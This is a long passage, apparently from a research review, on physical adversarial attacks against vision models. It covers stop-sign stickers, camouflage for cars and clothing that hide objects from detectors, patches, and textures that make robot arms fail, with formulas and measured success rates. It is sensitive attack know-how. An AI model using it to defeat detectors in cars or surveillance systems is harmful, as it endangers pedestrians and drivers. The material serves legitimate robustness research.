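The simulated solid objects needed much larger changes than the flat images, with a mean perturbation of 5.9 × 10⁻³ compared with 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, about a hundred times as much. This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the third dimension, because the experiments differed in other ways. The flat images turned by at most 22.5 degrees within the picture plane, whereas the objects could face any direction. The pictures and targets also differed, and the attacker altered the photograph itself in one case and a texture wrapped around a shape in the other. Athalye and colleagues report that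 a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, which fits the two-pixel example.

The classifier labelled the turtle correctly in only 2% of photographs and the baseball in 10%, so an attacker who would accept any wrong label succeeded in 98% and 90%. When the label was neither correct nor the target, it was usually close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball often became "coffee" or "bakery". These near misses suggest that the turtle's texture contains something the network associates with guns in general. If the pattern relied on a precise arrangement of pixels, a view that disturbed it would more likely produce "turtle" or an unrelated label.

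### How far the answer reaches

EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution. It can also fail within the distribution if the budget is too small or the distribution is too broad. As an extreme case, Athalye and colleagues note that no image can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. Their simulation was crude, with plain backgrounds and simple brightness changes, but the turtle was still classified as a rifle in real rooms under very different lights. The photographers walked around the objects and moved them up and down, so the 82% figure describes only those 100 photographs and doesn't estimate a success rate over any defined set of views.

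Distance was central to the original objection, but it got the least attention in the 3D work. The simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, a range of only 20%. The cat image had still fooled the classifier across a fivefold zoom, but it was a flat picture. As a car brakes for a stop sign, the sign grows by much more than 20% in its view.

Three of the four original sceptics took up this gap themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed the approach to real stop signs and optimized one pattern to lower a detector's average score over frames from many videos. Their target was Faster R-CNN, which first proposes boxes and then labels their contents. The attack nearly always worked when they pasted the patterns into video frames digitally. The detector found the clean sign in all 110 frames, but it found one altered version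 in only 1 of them and another in only 10. It found a third version, with a much more extreme pattern, in 1 frame of 40.

The two milder patterns did almost nothing when printed and fixed to a real sign. Faster R-CNN detected the signs with these patterns in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for an ordinary sign nearby. The extreme pattern cut detection to 37%, compared with 74% for the ordinary sign nearby. The comparison is rough, partly because the ordinary signs were smaller and so harder to detect.

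Every pattern that Lu and colleagues found to work across views was large and obvious. Athalye and colleagues had succeeded with subtler changes, although some of those were also visible. Lu and colleagues suspect that tiny perturbations add up numerically over many pixels, while bold ones look to the network like a feature of some other object. In a test that fits this idea, halving an image's resolution and enlarging it again undid all ten attacks on single images but barely affected the patterns built for many views. Detections for those patterns went from 1, 10 and 1 frames to 8, 18 and 1.

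So the objection held only for the attacks that existed in early 2017. EOT soon became a standard tool, and attackers have used it to design patches for arbitrary scenes and to defeat defences that randomly transform the input.

### Camouflage for cars

Much of the later work covers a whole vehicle in an adversarial texture to hide it from object detectors. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, found that averaging leaves the same weakness that the rear view exposed in the two-pixel example. They mapped the camera directions and heights at which three EOT-based camouflages failed, and these were similar for all three. Some views seem hard to attack with any pattern, perhaps because the detector can still recognize the car from its shape and unpainted parts.

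Their remedy puts more weight on the worst views. If Lᵢ is the detector's confidence-based loss in view i, which the attacker wants to be low, they minimize

τ · log Σ exp(Lᵢ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the worst view dominates. Take τ = 1 and two camouflages tested in four views. One has losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the other has 1.2 in every view. The average prefers the first, at 1.0 against 1.2. The formula above gives about 4.1 for the first and 2.6 for the second, so it prefers the camouflage without a blind spot. In practice the method keeps a running difficulty score for each view and draws hard views more often. With τ = 1, a view whose score is one unit higher comes up about 2.7 times as often.

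Lou and colleagues also built a more realistic simulator, which reconstructs the car from photographs and lets them change the lighting. Across six detectors in simulation, the full method lowered average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how completely and accurately a detector finds the cars, from 0.613 to 0.068. It fell only to 0.097 without the extra weight on hard views and to 0.126 without the relighting model, so realism contributed at least as much as the new objective.

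The group then covered a 1/24-scale toy car with printed stickers, took about 1,200 photographs per camouflage, and tested the detector YOLOv3 on them. Average precision fell from 0.913 for the plain car to 0.284. That is a strong effect, but much weaker than in simulation, where the same camouflage reduced YOLOv3's average precision to 0.023.

Three of the five older camouflages that the group tested on the toy car lost even more of their effect, and the ranking changed between simulation and photographs. In simulation, a 2025 design called GRAC beat a 2023 design called ACTIVE, with a lower score of 0.15 against 0.19. In the photographs, GRAC scored 0.63 and ACTIVE 0.33. Another 2025 design, GCAC, worked well in normal light (0.23) but hardly at all in dim light (0.82). Success in simulation is evidently a poor predictor of which object will work in front of a camera, at least when the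 simulator handles light crudely.

YOLOv3 is also an old detector, from 2018. Lou and colleagues tested the camouflage in simulation on two larger models that they had not used to design it. Both models still detected most of the cars, with average precision falling only from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP and from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO.

An attacker can design for several models at once, but their gradients conflict, just as gradients from different views do. If (3, −1) and (−2, 4) were the gradients from two detectors for the same view, the arithmetic would be the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, picked four detectors whose gradients were as different as possible, so that the camouflage would have to exploit weaknesses they share. They then divided the texture into small squares and rescaled the gradients within each so that no detector's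 gradient dominated. Rescaling each square separately mattered because two detectors' gradients may align on a car's roof but conflict on its doors. The camouflage succeeded on 82% of simulated images against convolutional detectors that it had not been designed for, compared with 71% when the group rescaled the gradients across the whole texture at once.

Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence fell below 50%. On a model car 1/18 of full size, the success rate was 66% against the four detectors used to design the attack, 73% against other convolutional networks and 71% against other transformers. Each rate was about 10 percentage points lower than in simulation. The drop is small compared with the one Lou and colleagues saw, though the two groups used different measures and detectors.

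In their experiments, a penalty on total variation, the measure of roughness that Sharif and colleagues used, made the camouflage stronger even in simulation. Without the penalty, success against other convolutional detectors fell from 82% to 68%. Fine detail is of little use to the attacker when an object is seen from many distances, since it blurs away in most of the views.

### Textures that make robots fail

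The newest targets are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts adversarial textures on the objects the robot has to handle. The usual simulator for such robots provides no gradients for an object's appearance. *Tex3D* therefore renders the scene in the simulator and the object in a second, differentiable renderer, then pastes the object into place. The combined image again follows the formula Mx + b, with the simulator supplying b.

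In simulation, the textures raised the average task failure rate from 24% to 88% for OpenVLA, a widely used open model, and from 3% to 69% for π0.5, the most reliable of the four models tested. Random noise on the same objects raised the rates only to 31% and 7%, so an odd-looking surface can't explain most of the effect.

Chen and colleagues also compared the textures, which wrap around the object, with flat adversarial patches. The patches caused failure every time under the original conditions, but only 67% of the time when the camera angle changed and 63% when the object turned. The rate for the textures stayed between 81% and 88%. With 3D-printed objects and a real arm, the textures caused failure in about 67% of trials as the object's position varied. Flat patches caused failure in 41% to 51% of trials, or 50% to 57% if the attackers had optimized them using EOT to simulate more views.

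Textures transferred well between related models and less well between different families. Those made for π0 caused π0.5 to fail on 49% to 58% of tasks, depending on the task type, while those made for OpenVLA caused it to fail on 28% to 37%. Without an attack, π0.5 fails on 1% to 6%.

The number of views an attacker must fool also depends on the robot's task. Lu and colleagues could suggest a vote over frames because a car's camera captures a sign many times before the car must stop. A robot arm acts on images as they arrive, and one bad grasp can ruin the whole task. Chen and colleagues exploited this by giving more weight to frames in which the scene changes quickly. In one example, the moment of grasping received a weight of 0.90 and the start of the movement 0.20. The textures caused OpenVLA to fail on 82% of tasks when every frame had equal weight, and on 88% when the critical moments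 had more.

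## Patches and stickers that cover only part of the scene

The turtle's texture and the vehicle camouflages covered an entire object. Many attackers can reach only part of a scene, such as a corner of a table, two strips of a road sign or the front of a shirt. Patches and stickers, like the eyeglass frames, stay within such an area, but the attacker can change the pixels there by almost any amount.

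The addition argument of Goodfellow and colleagues shows roughly how many fewer values an attacker needs to change when each change is larger. In the linear example, changing all 150,528 values by 0.01 shifted the sum by about 15. An attacker who can change values by 0.5 needs to change only about 3,000 of them, or 2% of the picture, for the same shift. A patch covering 10% of the picture would shift the sum by about 75. This is only a rough guide for deep networks, but it suggests that a small patch could be enough.

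### A sticker for any scene

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) tested a printed sticker on VGG16, an ImageNet classifier. The model classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker on the table and took another photograph, the model classified it as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

"Adversarial Patch" describes the attack with a patch operator, A(p, x, l, t), which applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch p and pastes the result over the image x at location l. Suppose the image is a row of four grey pixels, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), and the patch is (1.0, 0.0). Rotating the patch 180 degrees gives (0.0, 1.0), and pasting it at the second position gives (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.8). The patch replaces the original values 0.4 and 0.6, whereas an ordinary perturbation would add to them.

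The attacker then looks for the patch

p̂ = argmax over p of E[log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))],

where the average runs over random images x, locations l and transformations t. This is expectation over transformation (EOT) with two more things to average over. Athalye and colleagues needed their turtle to work from many views, but the patch must also work in any scene and at any place in the picture. An attacker who finds such a patch doesn't need to know the scene in advance, and could put the file online for other people to print.

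Brown and colleagues compared four patches on five ImageNet networks (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19):

- a patch optimized and tested on a single network
- a patch optimized on all five networks together and tested on each
- a patch optimized on four networks and tested on the fifth, which makes it a black-box attack
- a photograph of a real toaster, as a control

For each patch size, the researchers pasted the patch at random places into 400 random test pictures and plotted how often the network classified the picture as a toaster. *Adversarial patch* (2018), a commentary on the experiment, describes both white-box patches as very successful even at 10% of the picture's size, and far more successful than the toaster photograph.

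A patch that works in any scene needs more area than an attack on one known picture. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which untargeted attacks succeeded on most 32-by-32 pictures by changing one pixel, about 0.1% of the area. They also disguised the patch by keeping it close to a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign, and these versions kept much of their effectiveness.

Brown and colleagues explain the patch's effect by salience. A photograph often contains several objects, but ImageNet training counts only one label as correct, so a network has to learn which item stands out most. The optimization produces a pattern that stands out to the network more than any real object does. The weak result for the toaster photograph fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly. A detector labels each object separately, so Brown and colleagues expected it to report a toaster where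 the patch is and to label the rest of the scene as before. Hiding an object from a detector would then require a different attack.

The patch worked less well on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app for phones, where it had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the image. Brown and colleagues suggest that printing may be the cause, since they hadn't optimized the patch for printable colours. But the app also ran a model they hadn't used to design the patch, and they didn't test the two possible causes separately.

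Size also matters for patches against detectors. In *Suppress with a Patch* (2022), patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels never fooled a detector more than half the time, while patches of 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.78% of the picture, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The comparison used only eight pictures, but it included white squares of the same size to account for objects that a patch just covers up. A printed patch that appears 100 pixels across shrinks to 60 when the camera is 1.67 times as far away, so a fairly small increase in distance could defeat the attack.

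### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues took on a narrower task than Brown's group, since they only had to change how a classifier reads one known object. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for the change δ that minimizes

λ · ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), target)]

M is a mask, a grid of ones where the stickers may go and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it removes any change outside the stickers. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets its weight. NPS is the non-printability score from the eyeglass attack. The last term is the classifier f's loss J, averaged over many pictures xᵢ with the sign altered, and it is low when f outputs the attacker's label. Tᵢ fits the stickers to each picture, so if the sign is tilted in one photograph, the stickers tilt with it.

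Some of the pictures are real photographs of the sign at various distances, angles and light levels, and others are synthetic variations with different cropping, brightness and geometry. Athalye and colleagues had used only simulated views, and Eykholt and colleagues argue that these can miss subtle physical effects.

They found the best place for the stickers in two steps. First, they used a mask that covered the whole sign and penalized the size of the changes with the L1 norm, which adds up their absolute values. Under this norm, four changes of 0.1 get the same penalty as one change of 0.4, whereas under the L2 norm they get half the penalty. Spreading a change thinly therefore doesn't reduce the L1 penalty, and the search concentrates changes where they have the most effect. This showed which parts of the sign were vulnerable. They then put sticker-shaped masks on those parts and ran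 the search again with the L2 norm.

The attacks aimed to make two road-sign classifiers, both built by the group, label a stop sign as a speed limit of 45 or 80. LISA-CNN distinguishes 17 common American signs and was 91% accurate on its test images. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Targeted success, stationary camera | Targeted success, moving car |
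|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with subtle changes over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white "abstract art" stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| "Abstract art" stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Each stationary result comes from 15 camera positions, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign and up to 60 degrees to the side, so 66.7% means 10 of the 15. All five failures of the graffiti stickers happened at 5 or 10 feet. Some successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with the art stickers a probability of 0.37 for "speed limit 45" and 0.31 for "stop".

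In the road test, they drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles an hour, filmed it with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. The classifier gave the attacker's label for 84.8% of these frames, so the vote over frames that Lu and colleagues had proposed would also have produced that label.

The researchers cropped the sign out of every image by hand, so the classifier didn't have to locate it. They did this to match the clean pictures they had used in the search. They then resized the crops, which removed most of the variation in size that comes with distance. When they later cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the art stickers' targeted success rate fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still misread the sign 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, and any misreading may be enough for an attacker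 at a junction.

Both networks were also small. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one other layer, and it chooses among only 17 labels. To show that the method works on a larger network, Eykholt and colleagues put a sticker on a microwave oven, and Inception v3 labelled it a phone from 9 of 10 positions. With a sticker on a coffee mug, the network labelled the mug a "cash machine" from 10 of 14 positions and was wrong from all 14. Small network size therefore can't fully explain the attacks' success, although these tests used single objects at close range.

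### The dispute over detectors

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) soon objected to the hand-cropping. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the signs Eykholt's group had made, and neither detector was fooled. They argued that a detector has to find its own box around the sign and can't place it very accurately. The pattern would therefore have to survive shifts of the box as well as changes in scale, angle and light.

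Lu and two colleagues later fooled Faster R-CNN with patterns covering the whole stop sign. They also tried making extremely large changes confined to one region. On stop signs, these smaller patterns sometimes worked in digital images when the sign was far away, but failed at medium and short range. On faces, they didn't work at all. The researchers concluded that the detector's box-finding step acts as a natural defence.

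A detector also has many chances to find an object. YOLO v2 divides the picture into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. If an attack suppresses the most confident box, another box that overlaps the sign can still detect it.

In reply, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues changed RP2 in three ways (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, 2018). First, they made the loss the highest probability of "stop sign" in any of the detector's boxes, so each step of the search tried to lower whichever probability was highest at the time. Second, they placed and rotated the sign at random during the search, because their first patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture. Third, they replaced the size penalty with one on total variation (roughness), after finding that pixelated patterns lost their effect at a distance.

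The researchers filmed each altered stop sign starting from 30 feet away and continuing until it left the view. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign. They designed the patterns using YOLO v2, so running them against Faster R-CNN is a black-box test.

| Detector | Change to the sign | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% |
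| YOLO v2 | Two rectangular stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster over the whole sign | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Two rectangular stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These rates probably overstate the attack's effect slightly. They count every frame without a detection, including any in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign. Faster R-CNN also reported a sign only when its confidence was at least 80%, and a lower threshold would have left fewer frames without a detection. Even so, YOLO v2 missed the sign in most frames in all four of its tests, so a majority vote across frames would still have missed it. With Faster R-CNN outdoors, a majority vote would have detected the sign despite the poster or the stickers.

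In *Robust Physical Adversarial Attack on Faster R-CNN Object Detector* (2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues ran a better-controlled road test. They attacked Faster R-CNN directly, using EOT, and changed only the red part of the stop sign so that people could still read the white letters. They then put each of three altered signs beside a real one and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away. The detector found the real sign in every frame, but recognized the altered signs as stop signs in 1 of 380 frames, 0 of 421 and 0 of 340.

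Making the detector output a chosen wrong label was harder. It labeled the first sign a "person" in 143 frames (38%) and the second a "sports ball" in 47 (11%), and in most of the other frames it detected nothing there. The signs also transferred unevenly to seven other detectors in an indoor test with 15 photographs per sign. Six of the seven found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted version. The "person" version transferred better, and three of the seven recognized it as a stop sign in four photographs or fewer.

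Lu and colleagues were right about the signs they tested. But attackers later overcame the detectors' resistance by including the search for boxes in the optimization, at least when they had the detector's weights and could cover the whole sign. An attack that used two stickers against a different detector lost most of its effect outdoors.

Some results also supported the expectation that a detector would classify a patch as an object in its own right. Eykholt and colleagues designed a sticker to make YOLO v2 detect a stop sign and put several copies on a wall and a cupboard. From within 10 feet, the model detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They call these results preliminary. *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of physical patches for attacking detectors, includes a digital test in which patches produced their intended label 23% to 50% of the time on the detector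 used to design them.

### Clothes

A road sign stays flat, but a shirt wrinkles whenever its wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured this movement and built it into the attack. They printed a checkerboard on a shirt, filmed people walking in it, and tracked up to 128 corners of the board from frame to frame. A thin plate spline, a standard formula for bending a flat sheet, then gave the displacement of every other point on the shirt:

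Δ(φ, ψ) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ · U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

Here φ and ψ are the point's coordinates, and rᵢ is its distance from corner i. The first three terms can shift, stretch or slant the whole sheet, and the sum adds the bending. Xu and colleagues fitted one such formula for horizontal movement and another for vertical, choosing the coefficients so that each corner landed where it appeared in the next frame.

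The rest of the method resembles the attack on stop signs. It lowers the highest "person" probability assigned to any box, averaged over about 2,000 video frames and many random transformations. The researchers also printed 960 colours on a shirt to learn how the fabric changed each one.

The table shows how often YOLOv2 missed a person wearing each pattern. The flat patch is an earlier design, meant for a person to carry on a piece of cardboard.

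| Pattern on the shirt | Digital | Real shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Flat patch | 24% | 18% |
| Same method without the bending formula | 48% | 37% |
| With the bending formula | 74% | 57% |

Real shirts fooled the detector 64% of the time indoors and 47% outdoors. The rate was 59% with new people in new places, so the pattern also worked beyond its training videos. Sitting down covered part of the shirt and reduced the rate to 32%. Even in simulation, a shirt designed for only one of YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN fooled the other just 10% to 13% of the time. A shirt designed for both, with more weight on whichever was harder to fool, fooled them 53% and 47% of the time in simulation.

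Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, found instead that simulating random crumpling made their patches less effective. They optimized the patches over 10,000 photographs of people. The most successful sweatshirts, designed without any model of how the fabric bends, hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs of them being worn.

The two results may be compatible. Xu and colleagues copied the movements of a real shirt and tested on video of people walking, while Wu and colleagues used random distortions and tested on still photographs. The crumpling version did worse even on flat posters, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra distortions made the optimization harder. If so, their result would be weak evidence about fabric. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which also models wrinkles and curvature, reports success of up to 100% against YOLOv2 when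 the wearer stood still and up to 77% when the wearer moved.

Wu and colleagues also used controls to measure how much of the effect comes from covering the body. In simulation, a plain grey patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision for people from 63.6% to 48.0%, and the adversarial patch lowered it to 10.7%. On a version of Faster R-CNN not used in the search for the patch, grey lowered the score from 82.2% to 50.0%, and the same adversarial patch lowered it to 21.5%. Covering the torso therefore explains part of the drop, but the pattern lowers precision much further. Printed posters of the patch worked poorly when held upside down, which also suggests that the exact pattern matters.

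To find out why printed patches were weaker than digital ones, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls, which were small printed photographs dressed in paper patches. The dolls had no fabric and the prints were sharp, yet the patches did only slightly better on them than on full-sized posters. The researchers therefore attribute most of the loss to the camera, including its pixels, processing and image compression.

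### Distance

When a person in an adversarial shirt walks away from the camera, the patch still covers the same share of the body, but the camera records less of its detail. In the T-shirt experiments, the attack worked well at distances up to about 4 metres and angles within 20 degrees of straight on. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

Larger patches make attacks more effective, at least up to a point. *Area is all you need* (2023) notes that attack success and patch size have risen together over the years, so some of the apparent progress may come from bigger patches. The smaller patterns on Wu and colleagues' sweatshirts also did worse than the larger ones.

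Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, instead tried to make the detail coarser, because larger blocks of one colour lose only their edges when the pattern blurs at a distance. During the search, their method groups nearby pixels of similar colour and gives each group its average colour. Every pixel then receives the average gradient of its group, so the whole group changes colour together. The method needed at least about 1,000 groups to work, and adding more brought no improvement.

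In simulation, their best patch reduced YOLOv2's average precision to 16%, compared with 25% for the flat patch that Xu and colleagues had also tested. For the physical test, they put a screen showing the patches in front of life-sized cardboard figures of six celebrities, to keep pose, position and lighting the same for every patch. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away and up to 45 degrees to either side. The coarser patches usually did better than the older one, and some still worked at extreme angles.

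Every patch tended to become less effective with distance, but the decline was uneven, and some patches were suddenly more effective at particular distances. The detector also became worse at finding cardboard figures without a patch as distance increased, so a simple count of missed people is misleading at long range. Bagley and colleagues also tried the patches on other detectors in the physical set-up, but did not consider the transfer good enough to report.

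Other recent tests also mostly show that patches weaken with distance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision on 540 frames containing a printed patch recovered from 60% at the closest range to 85% at 9 metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success for 24-centimetre patches worn by people, somewhat higher at 1 to 1.5 metres than at half a metre. But 1.5 metres was the longest distance tested, which is very close for a surveillance camera.

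*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a car approached a pedestrian wearing an A4-sized patch on the chest, from 20 metres away until it touched them. YOLO v4-tiny, a small detector, easily detected the pedestrian when they wore a blank sheet instead. With the patch, it missed them continuously for more than two seconds, from less than 4 metres away until contact.

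The researchers concentrated on close range because they thought a failure farther away was unlikely to be dangerous, which seems doubtful for a fast car. A car takes more than two seconds to cover 4 metres only if it is driving at less than about 7 kilometres an hour. At 50 kilometres an hour it takes about 0.3 seconds, so to stop in time the car would have had to start braking well before the patch took effect. A patch with this range is a much greater threat to a car that is parking or creeping through a crowd than to one at normal speed.

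## How much physical constraints shrink the set of fooling inputs

An attacker limited to a patch on a shirt, or to a texture that has to work from every side, has far less freedom than one who can change the input directly. Such a constraint can reduce the number of inputs that fool the classifier, the number of independent directions in which the attacker can change the image, or the share of attacks that succeed after a search. It can also raise the size of the smallest perturbation that works. These four quantities can change by very different amounts, so how much a constraint limits the attacker depends on which one is measured.

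Suppose a picture has 100 grey pixels, and a linear classifier gives each a weight of 1. The attacker can move each pixel up or down by one unit, and the label flips if the weighted sum rises by at least 40. Now suppose 50 of the pixels are fixed because they belong to a background that the attacker can't repaint.

| Measure | All 100 pixels free | 50 pixels frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns (each free pixel moves exactly one unit) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 million |
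| Directions to move in | 100 | 50 |
| Smallest change per pixel that works | 0.4 units | 0.8 units |
| Does a gradient search succeed? | yes | yes |

Freezing half the pixels leaves only about one in 2 × 10¹⁹ of the fooling patterns. For an attacker who guesses at random, the chance of success falls from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 475 million. But an attacker who follows the gradient raises every free pixel, reaches 50 and still flips the label in one step.

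Physical constraints lower the success rate only for pictures that were already harder to attack. If the score must rise by 60 to flip the label, the attacker has to change each of the 50 free pixels by 1.2 units, so the picture is safe from an attacker limited to smaller changes. Similarly, heavy penalties on roughness and unprintable greys made impersonation with the near-infrared eyeglasses only slightly less successful.

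### Volume and dimension

Volume is a poor measure partly because real photographs take up almost none of input space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated this share by computing the volume of a box around all the pictures of one class. For 96-by-96 pictures of vegetable seeds, the average box filled about one part in 10³⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the space of possible images. The estimate is rough because they made the 30,000 pictures in each class by cropping, rotating and filtering 300 originals. Even so, confining an attacker to realistic pictures removes almost all of the space without excluding any picture that a camera would record.

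The same measurement weakens one theoretical argument that fooling inputs must exist. The argument assumes that each class is spread fairly evenly over a large region of a high-dimensional space. Most points in such a region lie close to its edge, so a small change would move them across it. But real classes are so concentrated that one well-known lower bound on the chance of an adversarial example is negative, and therefore uninformative.

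Inputs that share a label can fill little of a space and still extend in almost every direction. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs to which a network gives one label with more than 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. To count the directions in which the samples varied, they used the participation ratio,

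(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Variances of 3, 3 and 0 give 36/18 = 2, because the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the third.

For an ordinary ResNet-50, the ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of a single kind of object. Some of that gap probably comes from the method, since a sample that starts as noise and moves only a short way keeps most of the noise's variance. Robust training narrows the gap but doesn't close it. On 32-by-32-pixel images, which have 3,072 values, the most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs.

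An attacker who can't perturb the input in most directions may therefore still be able to reach some fooling inputs. How far away those inputs are is a separate question that depends on the perturbation budget.

### How lost dimensions trade against budget

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, derived a rule for this trade from a linear classifier, f(x) = wᵀx + b, whose label is the sign of f. The attacker may change only d of the n input values, and the L_p norm of the change may not exceed ε. The largest possible shift in f is then

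ε · ‖w_V‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where w_V lists the weights of the values that the attacker controls. With an L-infinity budget, p is infinite and q is 1, so the shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This is the addition argument again, restricted to the values within reach. With an L2 budget, q is also 2, and the shift is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The attack works if the shift is at least |f(x)|.

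Now choose the d values at random. On average, the sum of |wᵢ|^q over them is d/n of the sum over all n values. Taking the q-th root gives

‖w_V‖_q ≈ (d/n)^(1/q) · ‖w‖_q

The weights and the pictures are fixed, so the success rate depends on the attacker's budget ε and the dimensions d and n only through ε · (d/n)^(1/q). Godfrey and colleagues write d/n as dim V / dim X, where V is the space of allowed changes and X is the whole input space.

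Deep networks are not linear, so the researchers tested the rule on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each of 10,000 pictures, they chose a random set of pixel values and let a 16-step gradient attack change only those. They repeated this for a range of budgets and set sizes, and plotted success against budget for each set size. When they multiplied the budgets by d/n for L-infinity, or by √(d/n) for L2, the curves almost coincided. The same happened with smaller networks on handwritten digits and on 32-by-32 pictures.

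Success on ImageNet fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. That threshold depends on the L-infinity budgets tested because, by the rule, an attacker with 1% of the values and ten times the budget does as well as one with 10%.

The eyeglass frames cover 6.5% of the picture. If those pixels behaved like a random sample, the attacker would need 1/0.065, or about 15 times, the L-infinity budget of an attacker who can change the whole picture. In L2 the factor is the square root of that, about 4. A whole-picture L-infinity budget of 4/255 becomes roughly 62/255 on the frames, which is visible but easy to print. Changing every value on the frames by half the brightness range would have about the same effect as changing the whole picture by 8/255, twice what the ImageNet models on RobustBench are trained to resist. These estimates rely on a linear approximation,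 which is less accurate for changes this large, so they give an order of magnitude at best.

The rule does not hold for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Here q is infinite, and the attacker does best by putting the entire allowed change into the one value with the largest weight. An attacker who loses a random half of the values can usually find another with nearly as large a weight, so the loss weakens the attack only slightly. In the tests on handwritten digits, the curves for large sets of values lay close together without any rescaling, although the attack algorithm may have performed badly under this norm.

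### Regions that an attacker chooses

The L-infinity budget a real attacker needs depends on which pixels they can change, and those are not chosen at random. Suppose four values have weights of size 3, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. The weights of a random pair add up to 4 on average, and an attacker limited to a pair with that sum needs twice the budget. An attacker who can choose the values with weights 3 and 2 gets a sum of 5 and needs only 1.6 times the budget. One limited to weights 1 and 2 needs 2.7 times. Eykholt and colleagues searched for the vulnerable parts of a stop sign before placing their stickers, which is like looking for the values with the largest weights. Someone who must wear the pattern on their glasses has less choice, and the camera also forces neighbouring pixels to change together.

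Godfrey and colleagues expect that well-chosen subspaces would give higher success than their random ones. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) let the attacker choose the subspace. They define its fooling rate as the share of test inputs that the attacker can push from one label to another by moving at most ε within it. In the extreme case, the subspace has one dimension, and the attacker adds the same pattern, scaled up or down, to every picture. Other researchers had already found such universal perturbations, and the toaster patch is closely related to them.

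How many separate directions work for a single picture? Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, answered this with a short piece of geometry. Let α be the increase in loss needed for an error, divided by the largest increase that the L2 budget allows in a straight line along the gradient. The largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that all reach the required increase is then

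k = 1/α², rounded down,

or the number of input values, if that is smaller. An attacker who needs half of the maximum increase has 4 such directions, and one who needs a fifth has 25. Doubling the budget halves α, which quadruples the number of directions. The large changes that physical attackers can make therefore do more than offset lost pixels, because they also leave more patterns to choose from.

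On handwritten digits, which have 784 values, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions per picture for a simple network, and 25 of them also fooled a second network. A random mixture of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found only 15 directions, of which about 2 also fooled the second network. Their L2 budget of 5 was generous, since it allows every pixel to change by an average of about 18% of the brightness range.

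They also measured how much more an input must change to fool a second network as well. Along an adversarial direction, the first network's label flipped at an average distance of 1.64, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 nearer or further. The gap was 0.63 when the second network had trained on adversarial examples. An attacker who goes modestly past the first boundary will often cross the second too.

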